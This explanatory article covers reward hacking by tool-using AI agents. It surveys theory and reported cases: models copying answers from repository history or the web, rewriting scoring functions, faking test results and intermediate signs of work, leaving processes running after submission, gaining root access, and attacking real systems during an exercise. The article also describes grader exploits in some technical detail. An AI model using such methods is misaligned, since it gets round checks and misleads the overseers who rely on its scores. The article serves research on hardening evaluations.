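# Tool access and reward hacking: how network access, subprocesses and communication between agents widen the routes to unearned reward

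## What is reward hacking, and what does it have to do with tools?

Reward hacking is getting a high score without doing the task the designers wanted the score to measure. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. Researchers saw reward hacking in games and simulated robots long before it appeared in language models. It is now a problem for developers of AI agents, which are language models that can run programs, open files and fetch web pages. The ways an agent can cheat depend on its tools and on what those tools let it access.

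### Training on automatically graded tasks

Suppose a developer wants to train a language model to repair software better. The developer collects old bugs from public projects, along with tests that fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code. The model receives a bug report and the broken code, works on the problem and submits a result. An agent's complete attempt at one task is called a *rollout*. The *grader*, also called a scorer or verifier, is the program or model that computes the score, which serves as the reward. Here the grader runs the tests, which the model has not seen, and returns 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in high-scoring rollouts more probable, and the process repeats with the updated model.

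Gui (2026) points out in *Coding or Cheating?* that the method scales well because no human has to judge the results. For the same reason, no step of the cycle checks how a rollout got its score. A trick that passes the tests gets the same reward of 1 as an honest repair, and training makes either one more likely.

Passing the tests is a stand-in for working software. The *proxy reward* is the score the grader actually computes, as opposed to the outcome the designers want. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the difference between the two as a "proxy gap":

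Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

Here x is the task, y the model's output, r* the true value of that output and r̃ the proxy reward. Reward hacking occurs when training pushes the model towards outputs with higher r̃ but lower r*.

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that if the agent may adopt any stochastic policy, meaning any rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation, two reward functions meet this condition only when one of them is constant, and a constant reward gives the agent nothing to learn from. For a finite set of policies, however, useful unhackable pairs always exist. The theorem shows what is possible, but it does not predict that training will find the harmful policy. Whether a proxy can be hacked therefore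 depends on what the agent can do as well as on what the grader computes.

An *exploit* is a sequence of actions that earns proxy reward without doing the intended work. The *exploit space* is the set of all exploits possible with a given environment and grader. A developer can enlarge the exploit space without changing the grader by giving the agent more to act on.

Early cases of reward hacking were called specification gaming, and *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects about 60 of them. One agent was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over. In the racing game CoastRunners, a boat that scored points for hitting green blocks went in circles, hitting the same ones. A simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, which made the human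 judge think it had grasped the object. A simulated walker exploited a simulator bug to slide along the ground with its legs hooked together. The boat could not have known it was cheating, because it had no notion of what a race is for. It is harder to say the same of the systems in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a set of cases from METR, a group that tests advanced models. In one case, OpenAI's o3 was asked to write a fast numerical routine and wrote one that found the answer the scoring program had already computed and returned it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) covers cases from the boat to July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked the AI repository Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test.

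### Agents, tools and environments

A model can hack a reward without tools. Wang and colleagues' examples include chatbots that pad their answers or agree with the user because such answers score well. They put exploiting tools, test suites and logs in a separate class, because the model is then acting on the things people use to check its work.

A language model by itself only takes in text and returns text, so it needs other software to act on anything. That software, the *harness*, gives the model its prompt and tools and runs its tool calls. In the loop Gui describes, the harness sends the model the task and a list of tools. If the reply requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the record of the conversation and sends the whole record back. Otherwise, the reply counts as the final answer. The model and harness together make up the agent, and Anthropic's *Demystifying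 evals for AI agents* notes that anyone who evaluates an agent therefore evaluates both at once.

A *tool* is any operation an agent can call beyond writing text, such as a shell (a command line that can start almost any program), a browser or a package installer. Developers usually run the agent's code in a *sandbox*, an isolated system meant to limit what the code can reach. The *environment* is everything the agent can observe and change while it works, including services its designers did not think of as tools.

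The difference matters because an agent can usually do more with a tool than the developer intended. A developer grants a shell so that the agent can edit code and run tests, but the agent can also use it to read every readable file in the sandbox. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives an example. The agent had to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte server log, which takes about eight tool calls. In one run, o3 listed the contents of the task folder, found the grader's index, and copied the finished answers from it in two calls. The instructions did not mention the index. With that folder gone, the same agent solved the task honestly.

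Leftovers like this are common. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on reinforcement learning across many environments, describes 60 environments that exposed some form of the reference answer to the model, mostly through feedback messages, tool results or error texts. In 519 of the 2,698 tasks in one coding collection, the finished implementation was still on the repository's main branch. Krakovna and colleagues had already traced such failures to assumptions that designers don't state because the relevant details never occur to them.

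### One coding task in four settings

One case of reward hacking in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a coding model, involves a real bug in Django, a popular framework for building websites. A form field with several parts ignores the setting that makes some of those parts compulsory. The agent must fix the bug, and hidden tests determine its score.

With **text output only**, the model reads the bug report and the relevant code and writes a repair, which the grader installs and tests. The model can't open anything, but it can still guess which inputs the tests will use, perhaps from an example in the bug report, and write code that returns the right result only for those inputs. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, saw this in models that answered programming problems in a single response. Their two models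 from Qwen, an openly available family, passed some tests even under a strict second grader, and most of those passes came from hard-coded test cases.

An agent with **files and a shell** can search the disk for the answer. A software repository includes its own history, so if a task builder copies the whole project and resets it to the date of the bug, the copy may still contain the later, official fix. In *Maco-RL* (2026), a model working on a Django bug retrieved the fix from that history and then changed the faulty function to match. On other tasks, models copied the missing code from a leftover build folder or a duplicate source directory.

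Even if the builder has removed the repair from the disk, it is still public, and an agent with an internet connection can download it from the project's website or install a newer release of the software that contains it. Agents did both during training in *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026). It is hard to tell how often this happens. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched past test logs at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and found successful cheating of this kind in 0.1% of logs on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of such bugs. They give that figure as a lower bound. In *Avalon-M1*, network fetches accounted for 11 of the 19 perfect scores on another set. These figures can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of all logs and the second is a share of perfect scores only. Developers cannot always cut off internet access, because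 agents also need it to install packages and read documentation, according to *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026).

Finally, an agent may be able to see work that another agent has submitted. If that other agent has learned to trick the grader, its submissions show how to do it. Hu and colleagues gave clean models a few passing submissions from a model with this habit. The examples came from other tasks or earlier interactions, so the clean models could pick up only a method. The researchers counted a submission as a confirmed hack only if it contained one of three known tricks, passed the ordinary grader and failed the strict one. After three examples, 51.5% of Claude Opus 4.7's submissions were confirmed hacks, compared with 0.8% of GPT-5.5's. This difference may have as much to do with propensity (how likely an agent is to use an exploit it has found) as with ability.

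These hacks earn undeserved scores in two ways. Hard-coded results and borrowed tricks produce software that does not work but still passes the grader, which Hamin and Edelman call grader gaming. A repair copied from the history or the web does work, so the grader is right to pass it, but the pass does not prove that the model can repair software. Hamin and Edelman call this solution contamination, and *One to More, More to One* (2026) notes that people often conflate the two. They need different remedies. Better tests do not help against a copied repair, because the copy is correct. Cleaning the disk helps only with answers that were already in the environment, which *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes from those an agent actively fetches.

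### Cheating in training and cheating in evaluations

An exploit that works in training changes the model, because the reward makes the same behaviour more likely afterwards. In an evaluation the weights stay fixed, but the score misleads anyone who takes it as a measure of skill.

Models receive no reward for their scores in METR's tests, so METR infers that they cheat there out of a habit from training, where cheating was rewarded. Gui takes the same view after giving models 20 hard tasks from large projects such as Linux, in a sandbox with no network access and no trace of the answers. Nearly every model searched for the answers anyway. METR likewise saw agents write code to read stored solutions that did not exist. These searches look like habit, but neither METR nor Gui could inspect how the commercial models were trained, and a model that is good at solving problems might think of searching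 for the first time when it gets stuck.

Thaman tested two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training. The one whose later training relied on reinforcement learning used exploits in 13.9% of runs, compared with 0.6% for the other. Reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap, because the models' later training also differed in other ways. Hu and colleagues trained four open models on documents about how testing software works, then used reinforcement learning with a grader they knew could be tricked. All four models began to trick the grader during reinforcement learning, although their instructions did not mention cheating. This shows that training can produce this behaviour, but not how much of the cheating by commercial models has the same origin.

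### Reward hacking and mistakes about scope

An agent may also overstep because it has misunderstood the limits of its task. The US standards agency NIST counts any violation of the evaluator's intent as cheating, whatever the model understood, because the violation spoils the measurement either way. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "cheating" for actions that are out of scope or against the rules, without necessarily implying intent to deceive. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* says that models which describe such actions as permitted may have genuinely misunderstood.

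Applying a definition of reward hacking still requires judgment about which actions count. Gui treats an ordinary look through a project's full history as honest work, even if it turns up a later fix, and also accepts a fix that the model remembers from its training data. But Gui counts searching the repository's raw storage for deleted versions as hacking. Thaman checked 50 runs that an automatic classifier had flagged and found three false alarms. In each, the agent had listed a folder but made no use of what it found.

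A model's own answers sometimes show whether it knew it was going against the user's intention. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the numerical routine matched what the user intended, and o3 said no every time. On another task, which allowed only a small set of operations, METR could not tell whether models used forbidden ones to get a better score or because they had forgotten the rule.

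Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a harder case. Claude models in hacking exercises reached the open internet and broke into the systems of three real organisations. The instructions had falsely described a simulation with no internet access, and the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise, as Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026) reported. A later assessment by Anthropic made it less clear that this was an honest mistake about scope. One model, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, yet it had clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and its actions were consistent with knowing this. When Anthropic altered the transcript to make the real setting plainer, the model acknowledged a greater possibility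 of real harm and still attacked. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned. It also found that the models had never stopped trying to solve the exercises, which distinguishes these runs from ones in which a model gets the score without doing the work.

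## Why can one more tool add more than one more exploit?

An agent can combine a new tool with every tool it already has, and the new tool may let it reach places the developer never considered. One addition can therefore open many routes to unearned reward. The agent won't necessarily cheat more often, though, because the tool may also make the honest work easier.

### More exploits, but not always more hacking

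Suppose the grader stays the same and the agent may ignore any tool. Let A be the agent's current tools and B the same tools plus one more. Every sequence of actions available with A is still available with B, because the agent can leave the new tool alone. The grader scores the old sequences as before, so every old exploit still works. If E(A) is the exploit space with tools A, then:

if A ⊆ B, then E(A) ⊆ E(B)

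If the agent keeps its old tools and the grader stays the same, a new tool may add no exploits, but it cannot remove any. Replacing a general shell with a few narrow commands breaks the first condition and makes some old sequences of actions impossible. Adding a tool while also making the grader inspect the record of tool calls breaks the second. Even an unchanged grader may work from different material once the agent has new tools. *Proof-of-Use* (2025), a paper on research agents, notes that an agent with a search engine or browser influences the information that later goes into its own reward.

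A new tool can add exploits and still lower the rate of hacking. Suppose an agent solves 20% of its tasks honestly and uses an exploit on half of the rest, so it hacks on 40% of its tasks. A new debugging tool raises its honest successes to 70% but also adds exploits, and the agent now uses one on 60% of the tasks it can't solve. Its hacking rate falls to 60% of 30%, or 18%, which is less than half the earlier rate. In *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*, Lin (2026), who formerly led the Qwen team, considers reward hacking the hardest problem in training agents and much more dangerous once a model has useful tools, but still expects models with tools to win out because they are more useful.

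*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured something close to each effect. It altered the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, creating *blocked tasks*, which no agent can do as intended. The instructions took priority over the tests, so any pass was a cheat. On 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, models cheated more with a harness that had several tools than with one that only ran shell commands, and they also scored better on the original tasks. On a set of shorter problems, most models, though not o3, cheated more with tools than without. Part of that increase may come from extra tries, since the models had up to 25 turns with tools and 10 without. Zhong and colleagues suspect that training with tools had made the models more prone to cheat when they had tools.

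A blocked task cannot be passed honestly, so these comparisons could not show a tool making an honest pass easier. The researchers came closer in another experiment, where they let the models stop and flag the task for a human. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The old exploits were all still available, but the models now had an honest way to finish, and two of them usually took it.

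### Counting the combinations

An agent might have five operations: listing a folder, reading a file, writing a file, running a program and submitting an answer. If order matters and operations can repeat, it has 5 possible sequences of one step, 25 of two and 125 of three, or 155 in total. Adding three operations raises the total to 8 + 64 + 512 = 584, so 60% more operations give almost four times as many sequences.

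Adding one operation to the original five gives 258 sequences, 103 more than before. Three of the added sequences use only the new operation, once, twice or three times in a row. The other 100 combine it with the original operations.

Most of these candidates are useless. Reading the same file three times earns no reward, and neither does submitting an answer before writing it. The count also leaves out the inputs to each operation, and a shell alone accepts an enormous number of commands. So 584 shows how fast the number of things a developer might need to check grows, not how many exploits exist or how dangerous the agent is.

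Some exploits need several operations. An agent that copies a published bug fix must find out which version of the software it has, download a later release and put the repaired code in place. Without a network connection, it can still do the first and last steps, but they are harmless and earn it no reward until a connection lets it download the release.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, build a theory on this kind of growth. They treat good work as a list of separate qualities, only some of which the grader checks. Each tool adds at least one quality, namely whether the agent used it correctly. Each pair of tools that work together adds at least one more, such as whether the agent passed the output of one properly to the other. With T tools, the number of qualities is therefore at least

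N(T) = T + α · T(T − 1)/2

where α is the share of pairs that interact. If all pairs do, five tools give 15 qualities and 20 tools give 210. A developer who writes two checks per tool covers 10 of the 15 in the first case, but only 40 of the 210 in the second. Wang and Huang prove that the covered share tends towards zero if spending on checks grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. They expect this to be the normal case, because connecting a new tool costs about the same each time, while testing it against all the existing tools costs more each time.

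In their model, the agent divides limited effort among the qualities. It gives quality i a weight of λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the grader checks it and (1 − λ)wᵢ if not, where wᵢ is what the quality is worth to the designers, rᵢ is its weight in the score, and λ is how much the score, rather than the designers' aims, drives the agent. The agent puts less effort into unchecked qualities than the designers would like. The economists Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers likewise shift their effort towards the tasks an employer can measure.

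Wang and Huang conclude that hacking grows worse without limit as developers add tools, which goes further than their mathematics supports. If each tool works with only a handful of others, α shrinks as the collection grows, and the number of qualities rises only in proportion to the number of tools. Lower coverage also does not necessarily mean more distortion. If the grader checked nothing, every weight would shrink by the same factor, 1 − λ, and the agent would divide its effort exactly as the designers wished. The harm depends on how strongly the remaining checks shift effort towards the qualities they measure. Wang and Huang propose giving one model tool sets of different sizes and measuring the qualities that the grader ignores, but they do not report having run this test.

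### What the agent can reach

Counting an agent's tools leaves out what the agent can reach through them. A graph of the environment can show this, with a point for the agent and one for each file, program, service and machine. An arrow runs from X to Y if X can read, change, start or send a request to Y. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses this kind of graph for permissions. A user has an arrow to her own calendar but not to somebody else's, so she can open only her own, and the agent has a separate set of arrows.

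An agent may be able to reach a place it has no direct connection to. Suppose a sandbox blocks the public internet but allows a package mirror, an internal server that supplies software to install. If the mirror fetches missing packages from the internet, the agent has an indirect route to the internet. Reaching a forbidden place through a permitted service is called *transitive access*. A developer who reviews only the agent's direct connections will miss it.

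One tool can also add many routes by adding a single arrow from X to Y, which can connect everything that already leads to X with everything that Y leads to. If three points lead to X and ten can be reached from Y, counting X and Y themselves, the arrow creates up to 30 new connections.

Developers also add arrows without noticing. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examines skills, add-on packages of written instructions and scripts. Many agent systems run these scripts directly on the user's computer, where they inherit the access of the program that launched them, including its settings, stored passwords and network connection. Security researchers call this "ambient authority". Adding one skill therefore gives the graph an arrow to everything the host program can open.

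A chain of arrows is a usable route only if each service along it does what the agent needs. A mirror that only hands out packages from a fixed list won't fetch an arbitrary web page. The kind of arrow matters too. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026), a paper on multi-agent systems, separates the rights to send a message, to request an action and to approve it. An agent that can message a colleague with payment powers can't make payments itself, but it can ask for one, and the colleague may agree.

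The graph also changes during a rollout. An agent that finds a password or starts a new program may gain arrows that did not exist when the developer reviewed the sandbox. *FAVA* (2026), a proposed permission system, therefore adds points and arrows to its graph as the agent works and checks the updated graph before each action that has an effect. It repeats the check because an action that was harmless at the start of a task, such as a request to an outside server, can become dangerous after the agent has read a confidential file or opened something else sensitive.

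### Many attempts at a small chance

A route may exist without any agent finding it. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of finding an exploit, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one find is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

If an agent has a one in a thousand chance of finding an exploit on each attempt, its chance of finding it at least once is 9.5% over 100 attempts, 63% over 1,000 and 95% over 3,000. A small test can easily miss an exploit that a long training run will probably find. If a new tool doubles the chance per attempt to two in a thousand, the chance over 1,000 attempts rises from 63% to 86%. Removing a tool lowers the chance of finding exploits that need it.

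When p differs between tasks, putting the average into the formula always overstates the share of tasks on which the agent finds an exploit. Suppose p is two in a thousand on half the tasks and zero on the others. The average is still one in a thousand, but after 1,000 attempts per task the agent will have found an exploit on only about 43% of tasks, and more attempts can never raise that share above 50%.

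Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this effect in repeated attempts by language models to solve 128 mathematics problems and in repeated attempts to get models to answer 159 harmful requests. On each problem or request, success followed the formula. Across the whole set, average success usually rose far more slowly because a few very hard cases kept it down. Llama 3 8B Instruction Tuned was an exception because every harmful request eventually worked on it, leaving no such cases. These experiments did not involve reward hacking, but the same arithmetic applies to any search by repeated attempts.

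When a behaviour is rare, the queries most likely to produce it can be more informative than the average query. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each of many queries would produce a harmful response, then used the highest probabilities to predict what would happen with up to a thousand times as many queries.

Attempts may also not be independent. In training, p rises after the first find because the update reinforces the exploit. If agents can read each other's messages, one find may be enough for all of them. But attempts by the same model share its blind spots. If the model would never try a certain route, p is zero for that route, and more attempts will not find it.

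### Does taking tools away make a score safe?

A developer might hope to remove tools until the proxy reward becomes safe to optimise. Skalse and colleagues give a precise way to ask whether this can work, because they define hackability relative to a set of policies. Let J₁ be the expected true reward of a policy and J₂ its expected proxy reward. The pair of rewards is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

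J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, switching from π′ to π improves the proxy but worsens the true result. Removing a tool shrinks the set of policies, which can eliminate such pairs but cannot create new ones. This is the reverse of the earlier argument about exploit spaces.

Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point of true reward. If the proxy pays only for the attic, the proxy and the true reward form a hackable pair, because cleaning only the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms (1 point against 0) but less true reward (1 point against 2). If the proxy pays for both the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, even though the proxy pays nothing for the kitchen.

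If the proxy still counts only the attic but the kitchen is locked, which is like taking away a tool, the robot can clean the attic, the bedroom, both or neither. None of these options scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward, so the proxy and true reward are now an unhackable pair. The drawback is that the kitchen never gets cleaned.

This safety disappears if the robot may act at random. One policy might clean the attic 60% of the time and never clean the bedroom, while another cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the bedroom. The first policy scores higher on the proxy (0.6 versus 0.5) but lower on the true reward (0.6 versus 1.5).

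Skalse and colleagues' theorem about stochastic policies generalizes this point. It holds even for a restricted set of policies, as long as the set leaves room to adjust the probability of every action slightly in any direction, except when one reward is constant or both rewards rank all the policies in the same order. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If the weights for two rewards point in different directions, some small change in behaviour will raise one sum and lower the other. Limiting the set to policies that do well on the proxy, or to policies that are almost free of randomness, doesn't avoid the problem.

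Language models sample their actions from a probability distribution, so an agent with fewer tools still has a continuous range of policies. As long as it keeps that range, removing tools does not make an imperfect proxy unhackable under the theorem's assumptions. These include a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. They only roughly describe an agent working on a computer.

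More encouragingly, a finite set of policies always allows some useful unhackable proxy, but the developer's own proxy may not be unhackable. A small enough set can also make almost any proxy look safe. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to a set of two policies, where there is only one comparison to get right.

The definition is also very strict. It treats a tiny loss of true reward the same as a disaster, and it includes pairs of policies that training would never produce. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects it as too restrictive because almost no realistic proxy could pass. Skalse and colleagues agree that it may be too strict. They conclude that developers who optimise a reward must prevent hacking by limiting the possible policies or controlling how hard they optimise. Removing a tool can be worthwhile even if the proxy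 stays hackable, since it may eliminate the most damaging or most easily found exploits.

### An early experiment with finer actions

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), written before tool-using language models were common, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested what happens when an agent has more policies to choose from. They trained agents in four simulations: controlling cars in traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these simulations and also tracked the true reward.

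They used the term "optimization power" for the range of policies an agent can effectively search, and varied it in four ways.

| What they increased | Where | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | All four simulations | True reward fell for five of the nine proxies |
| Training time | Riverraid | Proxy and true reward rose together at first, then true reward fell |
| Precision of actions | Traffic | Proxy reward stayed about the same, true reward fell |
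| Accuracy of observations | COVID | Proxy reward stayed about the same, true reward fell slightly |

The precision test is the most relevant to tool access. The agent controlled a car's acceleration, and the researchers rounded its choices to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. Smaller steps gave the agent more actions to choose from without changing the model's size. With more actions available, it learned policies that did no better on the proxy and worse on the true goal.

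For four of the nine proxies, the change came suddenly as models grew. In one traffic simulation, a car had to join a busy motorway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small models let the car merge, which slowed the others a little. Models above a certain size stopped the car on the slip road. Motorway traffic then moved faster, which raised the proxy reward, but the average journey became longer because the stopped car never arrived. This was hard to predict from the results of smaller models.

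Making an agent more powerful did not always do harm. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger models flew better and survived longer, so they usually scored more points in the real game too. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, which kept it alive without flying.

These agents were small networks, each trained from scratch for one task. Finer control of a car's acceleration gives an agent more actions of the same kind, while a shell or a network connection gives it new kinds of action. Pan and colleagues found that a wider choice of actions can make a flawed reward more harmful, but their results don't show how much harm one additional tool would do.

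## What can an agent exploit with files, a shell and child processes?

A shell lets an agent run programs, often on the same machine as the tests, the reference answer or the grader. Even an agent without a shell gets some of this access, because the grader usually has to run submitted code to test it. As Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Grades the Agent?*, the agent keeps acting through that code after its rollout ends. It can therefore cheat during both the rollout and grading.

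### What the agent's code shares with the grader

A *process* is a running program, and a *child process* is one that another process has started. A child normally runs under the same user account as its parent and can open the same files. If the grader uses that account too, the agent's processes can usually read and change the grader's files.

Tests often load submitted code into their own process, so the code can read values the tests keep in memory or replace functions they call. Programs on one machine also tend to use the same clock, which matters when the score depends on speed.

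Houlamy and colleagues compared several common grading systems. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, runs its tests in the same container the agent worked in. A container is a sandbox with its own files and processes, but it shares the core of the host's operating system. DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, starts a second container for the tests but copies the agent's changes into it first, so any harmful file among them is present when the tests run. The standard grading software for SWE-bench also starts a fresh container, but it takes the result from a text log that the submitted code can print to.

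The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 write 429 attacks on tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, and the original graders accepted 230 of them. The model had read each task's tests and was trying to fool them, so this result is strong evidence of how vulnerable the graders are, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary agent would cheat.

### Reading answers left nearby

The simplest local exploit is to open a file that contains the answer. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of reward hacking, the agent works in a folder with a programming problem, a script that tests solutions and most of the test cases. It can view, edit and run every file there, so it can submit a program that looks up each answer in the list of test cases. Such a program fails on new inputs, so *EvilGenie* hides up to ten test cases from the agent.

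Hiding the file does not help if the answer is in memory. o3 traced back through the chain of function calls that led to its own code, found the answer that METR's scoring program had already computed, and returned it.

An agent may also reach an answer in a separate environment if a service connects that environment to its own. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library during training without seeing the original. The agent could check its work by sending inputs to the hidden library and comparing the outputs with those of its own version, but a weakness in the setup also let it write files into the library's environment. It used this access to reach the original program directly and copy it into its submission.

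The copy earned a positive reward, so training reinforced the behaviour. A check of the agent's own folder would not have found the weakness, because it was in a service that both environments used.

Most of the cheating OpenAI found was simpler, with models usually taking answers from public websites or a project's version history. OpenAI searched the models' written reasoning and found that cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the models in the Hugging Face incident. The reward may explain the increase, but so may the models' growing skill, and the trend alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

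### Altering the tests or the measurements

An agent that can edit the tests can delete the ones it fails. It can also leave them alone and replace something they depend on. Houlamy and colleagues describe an attack on a Terminal-Bench task in which the agent replaced a program for downloading files. When the test setup later used that program to install the test runner, the replacement installed a version that reported success whether or not the agent had solved the task.

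METR published some of the best-known cases in June 2025. On a competition programming task, o3 replaced the function that evaluates solutions with one that always returned a perfect score. On another task, o3 changed how the computer compared the submitted output with the correct answer, so that almost any output of the right shape counted as correct.

The routine that returned a stored answer also interfered with the timing. A graphics processor works separately from the main program, so a timer must wait for the processor to finish before stopping. o3 disabled this wait, which made its routine appear to take almost no time.

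How often this happened depended heavily on the tasks. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, one of its task collections, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that seeing the whole scoring function in RE-Bench may have given o3 the idea, and that it also made the function easier to bypass. But the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used a different harness, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing the scoring code. METR also thinks it may have missed many cases, because each of its two detection methods missed runs that the other caught.

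Instructions made little difference on one of these tasks. METR added requests to solve the task as intended or not to cheat, but with each wording o3 still planned to cheat in most of its 20 attempts. Human testers could earn money for high scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

A timer can also mislead when the agent's own code is no faster at all. KernelBench, a set of tasks about writing fast code for graphics processors, measures improvement as

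speedup = reference time / submission time

If a grader calculates speedup by dividing the reference program's running time by that of the agent's program, an agent can raise its score by slowing the reference. When both programs take 10 milliseconds, the speedup is 1. If the agent makes the reference take 100 seconds, the speedup becomes 10,000. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) report in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* that a model did this after they told it to attack the grader and let it read the grading code. The model found the reference program in memory and gave it pointless extra work, for a reported speedup of 93,862. Models without the grading code never found this exploit in 49 attempts, although the exploit didn't strictly require the code.

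### Faking intermediate results

Graders often check for signs that the agent did the work, because the work itself is harder to test. These signs may include an installed package, a running process or a line in a file, and an agent with a shell can create any of them without doing the work.

In one task that Zhong and colleagues studied, the agent had to set up a virtual screen so that a server could test web pages at three resolutions. Agents that the researchers had told to look for shortcuts found three ways to fake the setup. They installed empty packages with the right names, started a dummy process that looked like the display software, or replaced the program that lists the available resolutions with one that printed the three expected lines. Blocking any one of these tricks would leave the other two available.

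*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) includes cases with less obvious damage. In one, an agent had to write a script to monitor disk health. The script ignored the diagnostic data and produced ready-made reports based on whether a disk's file name contained words such as "healthy" or "failing". In another, an agent had to repair a script for copying a disk image, but replaced the copying with a link, which gives the same stored data a second name. The grader confirmed that the new file existed and matched the original byte for byte, but there was no independent copy, so damage to the data would affect both files.

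An agent can also fake the test results. Houlamy and colleagues describe an attack on SWE-bench in which the submission included an extra settings file for the testing software. The tests ran correctly, but code in that file overwrote each outcome before the grader read it.

### Leaving something running after submission

A child process can keep running after the program that started it exits. An agent could start one that waits for grading to begin, then reads test files that were absent during the rollout or changes the results. The agent's code may therefore have access to the tests even if a developer adds them only after the agent has finished.

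Some recent benchmarks guard against processes that an agent leaves running. In *sudo L7* (2026), a test of coding agents, the grading system stops leftover processes before grading starts, again after the automatic checks and once more at the end. Repeating this makes sense because the checks may run the agent's code, which can start new processes. The graders in *Multi-step SWE* (2026) also end the agent's processes before computing the reward. They run submitted code under a restricted account that can't read the expected outputs or write to the file that holds the reward. These precautions are weaker evidence of a problem than a recorded case of an agent using such a route.

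Files can also carry an exploit from one test to the next. One Terminal-Bench task asks for a single program that works in both Python and C. Its tests run the Python version first and then the compiled C version in the same environment. Houlamy and colleagues found that the Python version could replace the compiled program with one that printed the expected answer. Stopping every process between the tests would not prevent this, because the replacement is already on the disk.

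### Gaining higher privileges

File permissions protect the grader only while they apply to the agent's account. An administrator account, called *root* on many systems, can read or change almost anything in its environment. An agent that becomes root may therefore gain access to answers, tests and running programs.

OpenAI's report describes a training case in which an agent had to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site and make its update time read noon on 22 April 2025. The interface had no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment and found that its browser had root privileges. It used them to give itself root access, then changed the time through a running process.

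OpenAI had given the agent a browser to view and use web pages, but the browser had far greater privileges than this required. The agent received a positive reward because the post showed the right time and the score did not depend on how the agent achieved that. This is less clearly reward hacking than the library case, since the agent did produce the result the instructions asked for. OpenAI treats it as a related problem of agents using unintended tools. It found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the Hugging Face incident, especially when the expected tools were missing or broken.

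OpenAI's *o1 system card*, from September 2024, describes a similar case. OpenAI was testing an early version of o1-preview on a security exercise in which the model had to break into a program in another container and retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag". The target container failed to start because of a bug. While looking for the container, the model found that a mistake in the settings gave it access to the host's container management service, which could start and inspect other containers on the same host.

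The model briefly tried to repair the target. When that failed, it got the flag without breaking into the program that the exercise was about. It started a new copy of the container with an instruction to print the flag, then read the flag from the container's logs.

OpenAI called this behaviour benign and within ordinary troubleshooting. It also saw elements of power seeking, because the model had responded to an impossible goal by gaining access to more resources. The infrastructure did not depend on the misconfigured barrier for its security, so the model had not escaped OpenAI's control. Because this was an evaluation, capturing the flag did not change the model's weights. In the 2026 case, by contrast, training rewarded an agent for getting past a missing function by taking control of its environment.

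### Terminal Wrench and deliberate attempts to cheat

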